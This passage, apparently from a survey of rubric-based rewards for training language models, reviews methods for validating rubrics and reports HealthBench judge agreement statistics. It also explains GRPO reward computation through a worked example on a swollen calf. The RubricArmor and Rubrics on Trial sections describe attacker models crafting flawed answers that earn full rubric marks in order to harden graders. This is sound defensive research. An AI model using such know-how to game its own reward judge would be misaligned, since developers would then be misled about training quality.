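Bansal and colleagues distilled a rubric from about 100 expert-graded rewordings of search queries, and it had to pass a test before it could serve as a reward. They deliberately included rewordings that changed the user's question and others that copied it, as well as searches that found an answer and searches that did not. A judge scored the rewordings with the rubric, which gives the most weight to preserving what the user wants to know. The rubric passed if its scores separated strong rewordings from weak ones and ranked them as the experts did.

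A ranking test suits this kind of training, which depends on how the outputs for one question compare. Scoring every rewording 0.2 too high would therefore do no harm, but a rubric that reversed their order would reward the model for worse outputs.

However, the held-back grades came from the same sample as the explanations the researchers used to write the rubric. Agreement on that sample may therefore overstate agreement on new queries, and a fresh set of 50 would be a better test. Bansal and colleagues warn that agreement with experts is not evidence of safety or of fairness to different groups of users. They advise repeating the check whenever the domain, the documents or the panel of experts changes.

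### Expert writing as the standard

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) check rubrics against good text that experts have already written, so they need no new labels. They remove one section from a published research paper and have a model write a replacement of similar length. They reason that a good rubric should score the original section higher than the replacement.

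Ordinary rubrics failed this test, scoring the model's version higher every time. Judges without a rubric preferred it in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. The researchers then had a second model revise the rubric generator's instructions over seven rounds, using examples in which the first model's version had won. They used 52 sections from 13 papers and held back 5 of the papers for validation. On those 5 papers, the original sections went from 4.2 points behind to as much as 2.8 points ahead.

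The early rubrics listed the paper's claims and results and rewarded sections that mentioned them all, so each section became a summary of the whole paper. The revised rubrics reward selecting what belongs in each section. The researchers also tested the revised rubrics on human-written papers of different quality. Well-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and weak ones by 0.37, as one would expect if the rubrics measure good writing and not just signs of human authorship.

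The human evaluation is small. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B with the revised rubrics, then compared its sections with those of the untrained model, without knowing which model had written which. They used their own papers, on which they are experts, and preferred the trained model 16 times to 2. For story continuations, they preferred it 19 times to 1. With 18 comparisons, the true preference rate for the paper sections could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 97%. The researchers had also designed the method and knew what kind of writing it was meant to produce, so independent readers might prefer the trained model less often.

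The approach assumes that expert text is better, which may not hold in medicine. Skalnes and colleagues compared answers physicians wrote for HealthBench with answers a model wrote to satisfy an unrelated rubric. The physicians' answers scored higher on the physicians' rubrics only about 60% of the time. A developer who kept only the rubrics that favoured physicians' text could throw away sound ones.

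### When experts disagree

Every check in this section treats an expert's judgement as correct, but experts often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, and on 25.8% of those with criteria about emergency referrals.

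Disagreement between physicians limits how accurate a judge can appear. If two physicians agree 77.5% of the time and their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then appear to be wrong in 13% of comparisons with a single physician. The majority verdict of three such physicians would be right about 95% of the time. But 94.1% of the HealthBench cases have exactly two verdicts, so most disagreements are ties that the data can't resolve.

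Differences between physicians explain 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement does not come mainly from a few strict or lenient physicians. Differences between criteria explain 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case or on chance, and the data cannot separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Adding the patient's age or the duration of a symptom to a test question could therefore make an expert check more reliable. The improvement would be limited, since these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

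The question put to experts also affects the result. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five specialists rank AI-written reports on computer science questions. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes, and the specialists agreed on only 55% of preferences. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are good enough for ranking systems but not for checking individual criteria, because someone may prefer a report for reasons a given criterion doesn't cover. To check a rubric's deadline for seeking care, a developer has to ask several physicians about the deadline itself and record how their answers differ.

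## Checking rubrics when no expert labels exist

A developer who can't pay experts can still have models test the rubrics. These tests can show whether a criterion produces stable verdicts, whether another model rates an answer higher when it meets the criterion, and whether a bad answer can get full marks. But they can't confirm that a medical statement in a rubric is true unless one of the models has already learned the fact.

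The simplest test is to have the judge grade the same answer several times and see whether its verdicts agree. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge graded the same answer on the same criterion three times. On medical questions, pairs of verdicts agreed 94.6% of the time. For criteria that the trained model met in some attempts but not others, agreement was 90.5%. Consistent verdicts make the reward less noisy, but they can still be wrong.

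*PReMISE* (2026) also compares different judges, and checks whether scores change when a model rewords the rubric without changing its meaning. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts about the output of three AI research systems. Their kappa was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the strongest, so a rubric tested on poor answers may look more reliable than it will be once the trained model has improved.

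A criterion can also be clear but irrelevant. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) has five simulated experts list what an answer should achieve and rate how well each criterion serves those aims. The test mixes in impostors, such as generic statements about quality and criteria from a neighbouring field. If the impostors score as well as the real criteria, the ratings are of little use. The simulated experts are still limited to the underlying model's knowledge.

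### Rubrics on Trial

Models are poor at choosing between two rubrics by reading them. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked two models to identify the better version, either by reading the rubrics or by comparing answers written to satisfy them.

| Model and method | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
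|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading rubrics | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, comparing answers | 84% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, reading rubrics | 36% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, comparing answers | 77% | 76% | 65% |

The harmful criterion made the rubric longer, which probably made it look more thorough.

Rubrics on Trial therefore tests each proposed criterion on answers. It starts with an empty rubric and works as follows:

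1. A model proposes a new criterion, or splits an existing one into narrower ones.
2. A model writes an answer that meets the current rubric and the new criterion. It then edits the answer as little as possible so that it fails only the new criterion.
3. A model writes another answer from scratch, as good as it can make it, that meets the current rubric but fails the new criterion. It then edits this answer to meet the new criterion too.
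4. A verifier confirms that all four answers meet and fail the intended criteria.
5. A comparator picks the better answer in each pair. The program accepts the criterion only if the answer that meets it wins both times.
6. The process runs for up to ten rounds and stops early if the rubric stays the same for five.

Suppose the model proposes the criterion "Calculates the Wells score" for the question about the swollen calf. Deleting the calculation from an answer built around it may leave a gap, which would lead the comparator to pick the original. But an answer written from scratch can send the user to a clinician today without calculating a score. If adding the score doesn't improve that answer, the program rejects the criterion.

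The ideal test would train one model on each candidate rubric and compare the results, but this costs too much. Yang and colleagues prove that a cheaper comparison gives the same ranking under certain assumptions. Let π be the starting model, x the question, y an answer and r the rubric. Assume that training produces a model that always satisfies r and otherwise stays as close as possible to π, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The trained model then has this distribution of answers:

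π_r(y | x) = π(y | x, y satisfies r)

It gives the answers the starting model would have given, restricted to those that satisfy the rubric. A developer can sample them without training anything. But real training seldom achieves full compliance, and it can move the model toward answers that only appear to satisfy the judge. The method also replaces an average over many answers with two synthetic pairs.

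The researchers tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric from a single prompt | 71.1% |
| One round of revision | 73.4% |
| Many rounds, comparing rubric texts | 74.3% |
| Many rounds, without the pair written from scratch | 76.1% |
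| Many rounds, with only the pair written from scratch | 77.3% |
| Full method | 79.2% |

The best competing method scored 76.0%. The rubrics were also better for training. After a correction for writing style, Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.4 on Arena-Hard before training, 55.2 after training with single-prompt rubrics and 57.9 after training with the full method. GPT-4.1 graded this test and GPT-4.1-mini provided the verdicts in training, so part of the gain may reflect grading biases shared by that model family.

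The method depends on the comparator's knowledge. Yang and colleagues warn that the comparator may misjudge answers it cannot verify, such as complex code. In the calf example, a comparator that treats massage as harmless would not count a warning against it as an improvement, so the program would reject a sound criterion.

### RubricArmor

Many of the same researchers developed RubricArmor, which looks for bad answers that earn full marks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital misses the error. The method alternates between attack and repair:

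1. A model drafts a rubric from the question.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion despite a serious defect, and identifies the defect.
3. The judge scores the answer. The attack fails unless the answer gets full marks.
4. A quality judge confirms that the defect is present and makes the answer substantially worse.
5. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect, using a record of earlier attacks and repairs.
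6. The program accepts the revision only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer confirms that the valid criteria remain.
7. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

For the calf question, an attacker could write an answer that meets every requirement in the earlier rubric but also suggests taking a relative's leftover blood thinners. The rubric has no criterion that penalises this advice, so the repair would be to add one.

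With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as the generator, accuracy on the same nine sets rose from 70.1% with single-prompt rubrics to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew; on JudgeBench, one of the benchmarks, the average went from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

Removing either part of the attack lowered accuracy. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat questions, it was 69.1%, compared with 74.7% for the single prompt. The repairs may have penalised good answers for unconfirmed defects. When the attacker wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect, accuracy was 72.8%.

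The researchers then trained three small models with several kinds of rubric. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were small. Qwen3-4B's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 40.0 before training, 41.7 after training with single-prompt rubrics and 42.4 after training with RubricArmor's.

A better first prompt might achieve as much as either method. Both papers test single-prompt rubrics on JudgeBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the generator and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. *Rubrics on Trial* reports 62% to 76% across the four categories, while *Rubric Armor* reports 83.5% overall. Different prompts or settings probably explain this gap of more than seven points. With the same generator, RubricArmor added only four points to its own baseline.

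In RubricArmor's main experiment, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was also the attacker, quality judge, repair model and reviewer. If it mistakes a correct statement for a defect, it can attack the statement, confirm the attack and write the error into the rubric. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes by the quality judge can end up in the rubric.

### Filtering criteria by agreement

Another approach is to discard criteria on which judges disagree. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, have at least three judges grade the same answers. If all the judges agree on a of n answers, the criterion's score is:

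q = (1 + a) / (2 + n)

The strictest version keeps only criteria with q of at least 0.80. A criterion with agreement on nine of ten answers has a q of 0.83 and is kept, while one with agreement on eight of ten has a q of 0.75 and is dropped. A criterion with agreement on two of two answers also has a q of 0.75 and is dropped, because two answers are too little evidence.

Requiring the judges to agree on every answer would discard too many good criteria. If three judges each make independent errors 4.5% of the time, they all agree on about 87% of answers. Even a good criterion would then pass this test on ten answers only 25% of the time, and on forty answers only 0.4% of the time.

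Chen and colleagues measured how well the judges' majority verdicts matched a set of reference labels before and after filtering, using kappa:

| Questions | Source of reference labels | All criteria | Filtered criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | Language model | 0.851 | 0.971 |
| Financial evidence | Language model | 0.883 | 0.973 |
| Law (JudgmentBench) | Humans | 0.604 | 0.743 |

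The financial results are weak evidence of correctness, because a filter that keeps criteria on which models agree will naturally raise agreement with another model. The filter also removed more than half of the criteria, keeping 286 of 624 for decisions and 81 of 195 for evidence.

The legal result is more important because people supplied the labels, but the correlation between a criterion's score and its agreement with the reference labels was only 0.127, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 in finance. Chen and colleagues say that the filter needs no human labels, but another experiment in the paper uses a five-member JudgmentBench panel of humans and models. If the filter used that panel too, it partly selected criteria on which models already agreed with people. The models were also more lenient than the humans, giving positive verdicts in 56% to 63% of cases compared with 47% for the humans,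 and filtering did not fully correct this.

### Rewriting the contested criteria

A developer can try to clarify a disputed criterion instead of deleting it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in October 2026 with 129,770 requests to five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used three datasets that already had human labels, HealthBench, SummEval (news summaries) and USR (casual dialogue).

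1. An editor, Claude Opus 5.5, splits each rubric into clauses. HealthBench's 34 standard criteria stay as they are.
2. The judges mark each clause on a fifth of the data.
3. A program selects the clauses on which the judges disagree most, up to five and never more than half of a rubric.
4. The editor rewrites each selected clause once, after reading the disputed answers and the judges' reasons. Where possible, the program attaches examples that all five judges passed or failed.
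5. The judges score the rest of the data with the revised rubric.

Han and Kim used the human labels only to evaluate the procedure's result. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation and recorded them in their own version-controlled file, not in an external registry.

They also included a random-clause control. Earlier research had found that almost any edit that adds examples or context can raise agreement, so comparing agreement before and after the edits would not show whether finding the disputed clauses had helped. In the control, the same editor applied the same instructions to randomly chosen clauses that the program had not selected. Each version had 23 rewritten clauses.

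The table shows all nine planned comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets. Judge agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. The measure of human agreement differs between datasets.

| Dataset | Judge agreement, change from original | Judge agreement, difference from control | Human agreement, change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
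| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among judges from 0.577 to 0.646, while agreement in the control stayed at 0.572, so the choice of clauses mattered. The judges did not move detectably closer to the experts, though the interval allows for a small gain or a somewhat larger loss.

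HealthBench showed no gain of either kind. Human agreement fell, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for nine tests. The experiment had little chance of detecting an improvement, because the editor rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those five covered 15% of the cases. A gain of 0.069 on those cases would have moved the overall figure by about 0.01. None of the five rewritten criteria had examples attached.

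Human agreement was lower with the rewritten disputed clauses than with the control on all three datasets, by 0.022, 0.007 and 0.012, although each interval included zero. Han and Kim suggest that disagreement shows where a clause has several readings but not which one the annotators intended. Suppose the calf rubric says "Recommends prompt care", and some judges accept an appointment next week while others require one today. If the editor changes the clause to "within a week", the judges will agree on the dangerous reading. The editor also belongs to the same model family as three of the judges, which may make those three more likely to interpret its wording the same way.

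### Why filtering and rewriting can give different results

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria. Judges match experts 95% of the time on six of them and 60% on the four they dispute, for an average of 81%. Deleting the four disputed criteria raises the average to 95% without changing any verdict on the other six. Rewriting the disputed criteria raises the average only if the new verdicts match experts more often.

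This could explain both findings. Disagreement can help locate unreliable verdicts, which is enough for a filter, but it doesn't reveal the right verdict, which a rewrite needs. The evidence doesn't settle whether this is the explanation, since the experiments used different subjects, judges and measures. Chen and colleagues also did not report human agreement after deleting an equal number of random criteria, which would match Han and Kim's control.

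Filtering out a requirement also removes it from the training reward, and agreement scores don't measure the harm this does. If judges disagree about the warning against massage and the program drops it, the trained model loses no reward for recommending massage. Han and Kim propose using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This seems the better use of a small expert budget.

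### Errors that models share

Agreement between judges or between rubric generators is weaker evidence when models trained on similar text share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

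Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Nine judges from seven families classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their average φ was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, according to the majority of 100 human annotators. Judges with independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

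In one case from Han and Kim's preliminary checks, two models made the same grading error. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked it as met for an answer that consisted entirely of requests for more information. Haiku did so after explaining that the answer should fail. An agreement filter would count this case in the criterion's favour.

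How far agreement can be trusted depends on the criterion. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. The figures are average correlations between pairs of raters:

| Quality rated | Two judges | Two humans | A judge and a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
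| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality, with checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The judges agreed with one another about acceptable language as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. This gap was smaller for checkable requirements, which supports writing criteria that state the action and deadline.

Adding judges helped up to a point. For acceptable language, the researchers' figures imply that one judge's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two human raters' scores. Five judges together reached about 0.38, and an unlimited number of similar judges would reach about 0.40. The remaining human rater reached 0.43.

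### Using different model families

Developers often take the generator, judge and checker from different companies, which can reduce favouritism toward related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Much of this effect was associated with the judges' tendency to favour text that was easier for them to predict. The choice of panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families.

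Other evidence is less consistent. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports ratios that exceed 1 when a judge over-credits related models more than others. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.02 to 1.22 for three Gemma judges and 1.00 to 1.05 for two Qwen judges, but 0.72 and 0.78 for two Llama judges. Mukherjee and colleagues found no detectable family effect in their health data.

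Favouritism may matter less in training than when comparing different models. All the answers to a training question come from the same model, so giving each one an equal bonus would not change their ranking. A preference for familiar phrasing could still change the ranking.

Mixing judges from different model families does much less to reduce shared factual errors. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93.

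Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of the false medical statements in a set of rubrics. The share that both miss is 0.2² + φ × 0.2 × 0.8:

| Relationship between the checkers | Error correlation φ | False statements that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 0.44 | 11.0% |
| Different families | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| Independent | 0 | 4.0% |

These correlations come from a language task, and medical errors may be more or less strongly correlated. If the correlations are similar, adding a checker from another company is worthwhile because it halves the number of missed errors, but a second model from the same family would do nearly as well. To get closer to 4%, the developer would need a check that doesn't rely on what the models have learned, such as comparing each dose and deadline with a current clinical guideline.

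## Scoring answers and updating the model

The training algorithm needs a single reward for each answer. A program can calculate it from separate verdicts on the criteria, or the judge can read the whole rubric and return one score.

### Two ways to compute the reward

Gunjal and colleagues call the first method explicit aggregation. The judge marks each criterion separately, and a program computes a weighted average:

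reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. If some weights are negative, the divisor is usually the sum of the positive weights. The program then sets any negative result to 0, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

In implicit aggregation, which gave Gunjal and colleagues their best results, the judge reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 10. A program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. This method needs no numerical weights and only one judge call per answer, instead of one per criterion. The researchers found fixed weights brittle but easier to interpret, since you can't tell from a rating of 6 which criterion the answer failed.

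A judge can also return a separate verdict for each criterion in one call, which saves money and still allows the verdicts to be combined in a weighted sum. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading tool, instead uses a separate call for each criterion so that the judge's opinion on one is less likely to affect the others.

Both methods give partial credit, which involves a trade-off that *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) analyses. If the judge's errors are independent, averaging K verdicts divides the variance from those errors by K, but partial credit also rewards incomplete answers. Rewarding only complete answers has the same drawback as putting several requirements into one criterion, because an answer that meets most of them earns nothing. If a model meets each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently, there is a 40% chance that none of eight answers meets all ten, so none is rewarded.

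### Group relative policy optimisation

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of several answers to the same question instead. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. Shao and colleagues used 64 answers, Gunjal and colleagues 16, and Lyu and colleagues 8.
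2. The judge scores each answer.
3. A program compares each reward with the others in the group and computes the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

The advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

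Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that the algorithm receives only the total reward, not a separate signal for each criterion. If an answer contains a correct warning but scores below average, the update makes the warning less likely, along with everything else in the answer. Training can separate the parts that helped from the rest only by comparing many answers.

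GRPO also limits how far each update can move the model. For each token, it maximises:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β × KL

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, making the token more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further gain. The KL term penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before training, and β scales the penalty.

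### A worked example

Take the question about the swollen calf and a short invented rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use:

| Label | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Tells the user to have the leg examined today | 1.0 |
| Important | Explains that the user needs an examination or test to rule out a clot | 0.7 |
| Optional | Names a less serious cause, such as a strained muscle | 0.3 |
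| Pitfall | Avoids alarming language | 0.9 |

The total weight is 2.9. Suppose the model writes four answers:

| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises an examination today and explains why, in alarming language | Essential, important | 1.7 / 2.9 = 0.59 | −0.26 |
| Explains calmly that a test is necessary and mentions a strain, but sets no deadline | Important, optional, pitfall | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 0.04 |
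| Does everything | All four | 2.9 / 2.9 = 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Advises an examination today in alarming language, without explaining why | Essential | 1.0 / 2.9 = 0.34 | −1.29 |

The mean reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.23. The update strongly favours the complete answer, as the developer wants. But it slightly favours the calm answer with no deadline and discourages both alarming answers, even though those would get the user to a clinician today. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this criteria compensating for one another.

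The advantages of the three answers that advise an examination today add up to −0.04. This group of answers therefore gives the model almost no net push toward the essential advice, although the essential criterion has the largest weight. If the last answer had instead scored 0.34 by meeting the important and optional criteria (0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0), the rewards and advantages would be the same, but the advantages of the two remaining answers with the essential advice would add up to +1.25. Such chance effects are less common in larger groups.

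The pitfall could instead be written as a fault, "Uses alarming language", with a weight of −0.9. Dividing by the positive weights would give rewards of 0.40, 0.50, 1.00 and 0.05. The advantages would stay the same, because GRPO removes differences in the starting point and scale of the rewards. The choice matters only when the program raises negative results to 0, because an alarming answer that mentions a strain would then score the same as one with no useful content.

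### What the group comparison does to the weights

A criterion affects training only if some answers in the group meet it and others don't. Suppose the model meets each criterion independently, and meets a particular one with probability p. The average push toward that criterion is then proportional to:

weight × p × (1 − p)

An essential criterion that the model meets 5% of the time gives 1.0 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048. An optional criterion that it meets half the time gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075. The optional criterion has more influence at first, even though the developer gave it less than a third as much weight.

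Larger groups are more likely to include rare behaviour. If 5% of the model's answers advise an examination, the chance that a group contains at least one such answer is 34% with 8 answers, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. If no answer in the group advises one, GRPO still favours the best of the inadequate answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that when developers rescale each criterion's scores within the group before adding them up, answers could get full credit on an essential criterion that they all failed, unless there is a safeguard.

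Dividing by the standard deviation causes another distortion. Rewards of 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.63 produce the same advantages as 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, so tiny differences, which may be judge noise, affect the update as much as large ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that some researchers omit the division for this reason. Without the division, however, questions with mostly wrong answers and a few right ones count for less, and these may be especially useful for learning.

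Other methods combine the criteria differently. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) sorts criteria into dimensions and normalises each dimension's score across the group of sampled answers, so that a dimension with many heavily weighted criteria can't dominate. But if tone and urgency are separate dimensions, they count equally, which would be a poor choice for the calf question. *Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to checklist items that distinguish the sampled answers. This reduces the influence of trivial items, but it could also reduce the influence of an essential item that the model rarely meets.

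### Yes-or-no verdicts and confidence scores

Yes-or-no verdicts often produce ties, and tied answers receive the same advantage. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore lists variation within the group among the requirements for a useful reward. One solution is to score answers by the judge's confidence, measured as the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no".

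Fan, Wu and colleagues tested this in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), using Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge. They measured how often the rewards put a whole group of answers in the right order, from most criteria met to fewest. On one dataset, confidence scores ordered 75.3% of groups correctly, compared with 31.4% for yes-or-no verdicts. Much of the gap arises because the measure counts a tie between answers that met different numbers of criteria as a failure.

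Confidence scores also change the criteria's effective weights. Suppose two criteria have equal nominal weights, but answers that meet "Uses headings" score on average 30 points higher on it than answers that don't, while the gap for "Gives a deadline" is 10 points. Headings then count three times as much as the deadline. In this experiment, the gap averaged 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9.

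Fan and colleagues tried to equalise the gaps using the correct labels, but the success rate fell to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. A method that limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers, and recalculates the limits for each group, worked better.

### Choosing a judge

Lyu and colleagues chose their judge by comparing four Qwen3 models with GPT-4.1, the standard HealthBench judge. They used 11,446 verdicts on answers to 1,000 HealthBench questions:

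| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4.1 | Approximate number of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.4% | 2,700 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.2% | 2,270 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.6% | 1,420 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.9% | 1,380 |

Increasing the model size from 14 to 32 billion parameters removed more than a third of the disagreements. Increasing it to 235 billion removed only about 30 more, so the researchers chose the 32B model.

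This was a sensible way to find a cheaper substitute for GPT-4.1, but it measured agreement with another model. If GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict as physicians 85% of the time, for example, a judge that agrees with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of verdicts could agree with physicians on anywhere from 73% to 97%, depending on how often the two models make the same errors. Physicians should therefore check a sample of the verdicts too, with extra cases for emergencies.

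A judge that agrees more often does not necessarily produce a better trained model. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on whole-rubric scores from four different judges. The model scored 26.7% with a 7B judge (22.0% when the judge rated answers without a rubric), 25.0% with a 14B judge (24.9% without), 26.2% with a 32B judge (25.4% without) and 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini (25.3% without). The rubric helped the smallest judge most. The differences between judges are small and irregular, and may be mostly noise.

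The choice of judge model matters more than the prompt settings. *Autorubric* compared three judges on 80 invented chatbot conversations, using labels that a model also wrote. Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the labels, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 19.4%. Removing the worked examples from the prompt or keeping the options in a fixed order changed these figures by less than five percentage points. A majority vote of all three judges matched 57.1%, fewer than Gemini alone.

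A cheap judge can be enough to rank systems. Gemini 3 Flash ranked three AI research tools in the same order as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, at a fifth to a sixth of the cost. In a small training run with *Autorubric*, judging with Gemini cost about $12 for 50 updates. Each update used 32 questions with eight answers each, so judging cost about a tenth of a cent per answer.

### Turning scores into preference pairs

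Developers can also use rubrics to create preference pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues did this in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) and called the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF).

They started with 130,000 instructions from public chatbot conversations. For each one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of ways an answer could fail, with an importance weight from 0 to 100 for each item. The training then worked as follows:

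1. The model wrote two answers to each instruction.
2. The 72B model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It did this 25 times, and a program averaged the scores.
3. If code could check an item exactly, the program averaged the code's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score.
4. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one.
5. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item and used them for DPO.

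A code check and a judge can each catch errors that the other misses. One answer to a request to translate a greeting into Spanish mixed Spanish with fragments of other languages. The code check and a judge without a checklist both gave it 100, but the judge with the checklist gave it 0.

In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added a requirement to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. It required the answer to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary information and use a suitable tone.

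Scoring took 92 hours on eight H100 processors, while the DPO training took about three hours. With 5 scores per item instead of 25, scoring took 40 hours, but the gains on difficult instructions were less consistent. Training with 25 scores improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. The checklists were weaker on safety, where they identified the better answer in 71.4% of test pairs, compared with 93.0% for a specialised reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues say RLCF is not a substitute for safety training.

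The answers in the pairs came from the model before training, so they don't cover new mistakes the model makes as it changes. In mathematics, Shao and colleagues found that answers from the current model gave clearly better results than answers from the starting model, especially later in training.

### Training without a judge

A developer could instead have a strong model write answers that satisfy the rubrics and train a smaller model to imitate them. Lyu and colleagues tried this with 3,000 HealthBench questions and three GPT-5.1 answers per question. Qwen3-4B's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no sustained improvement.

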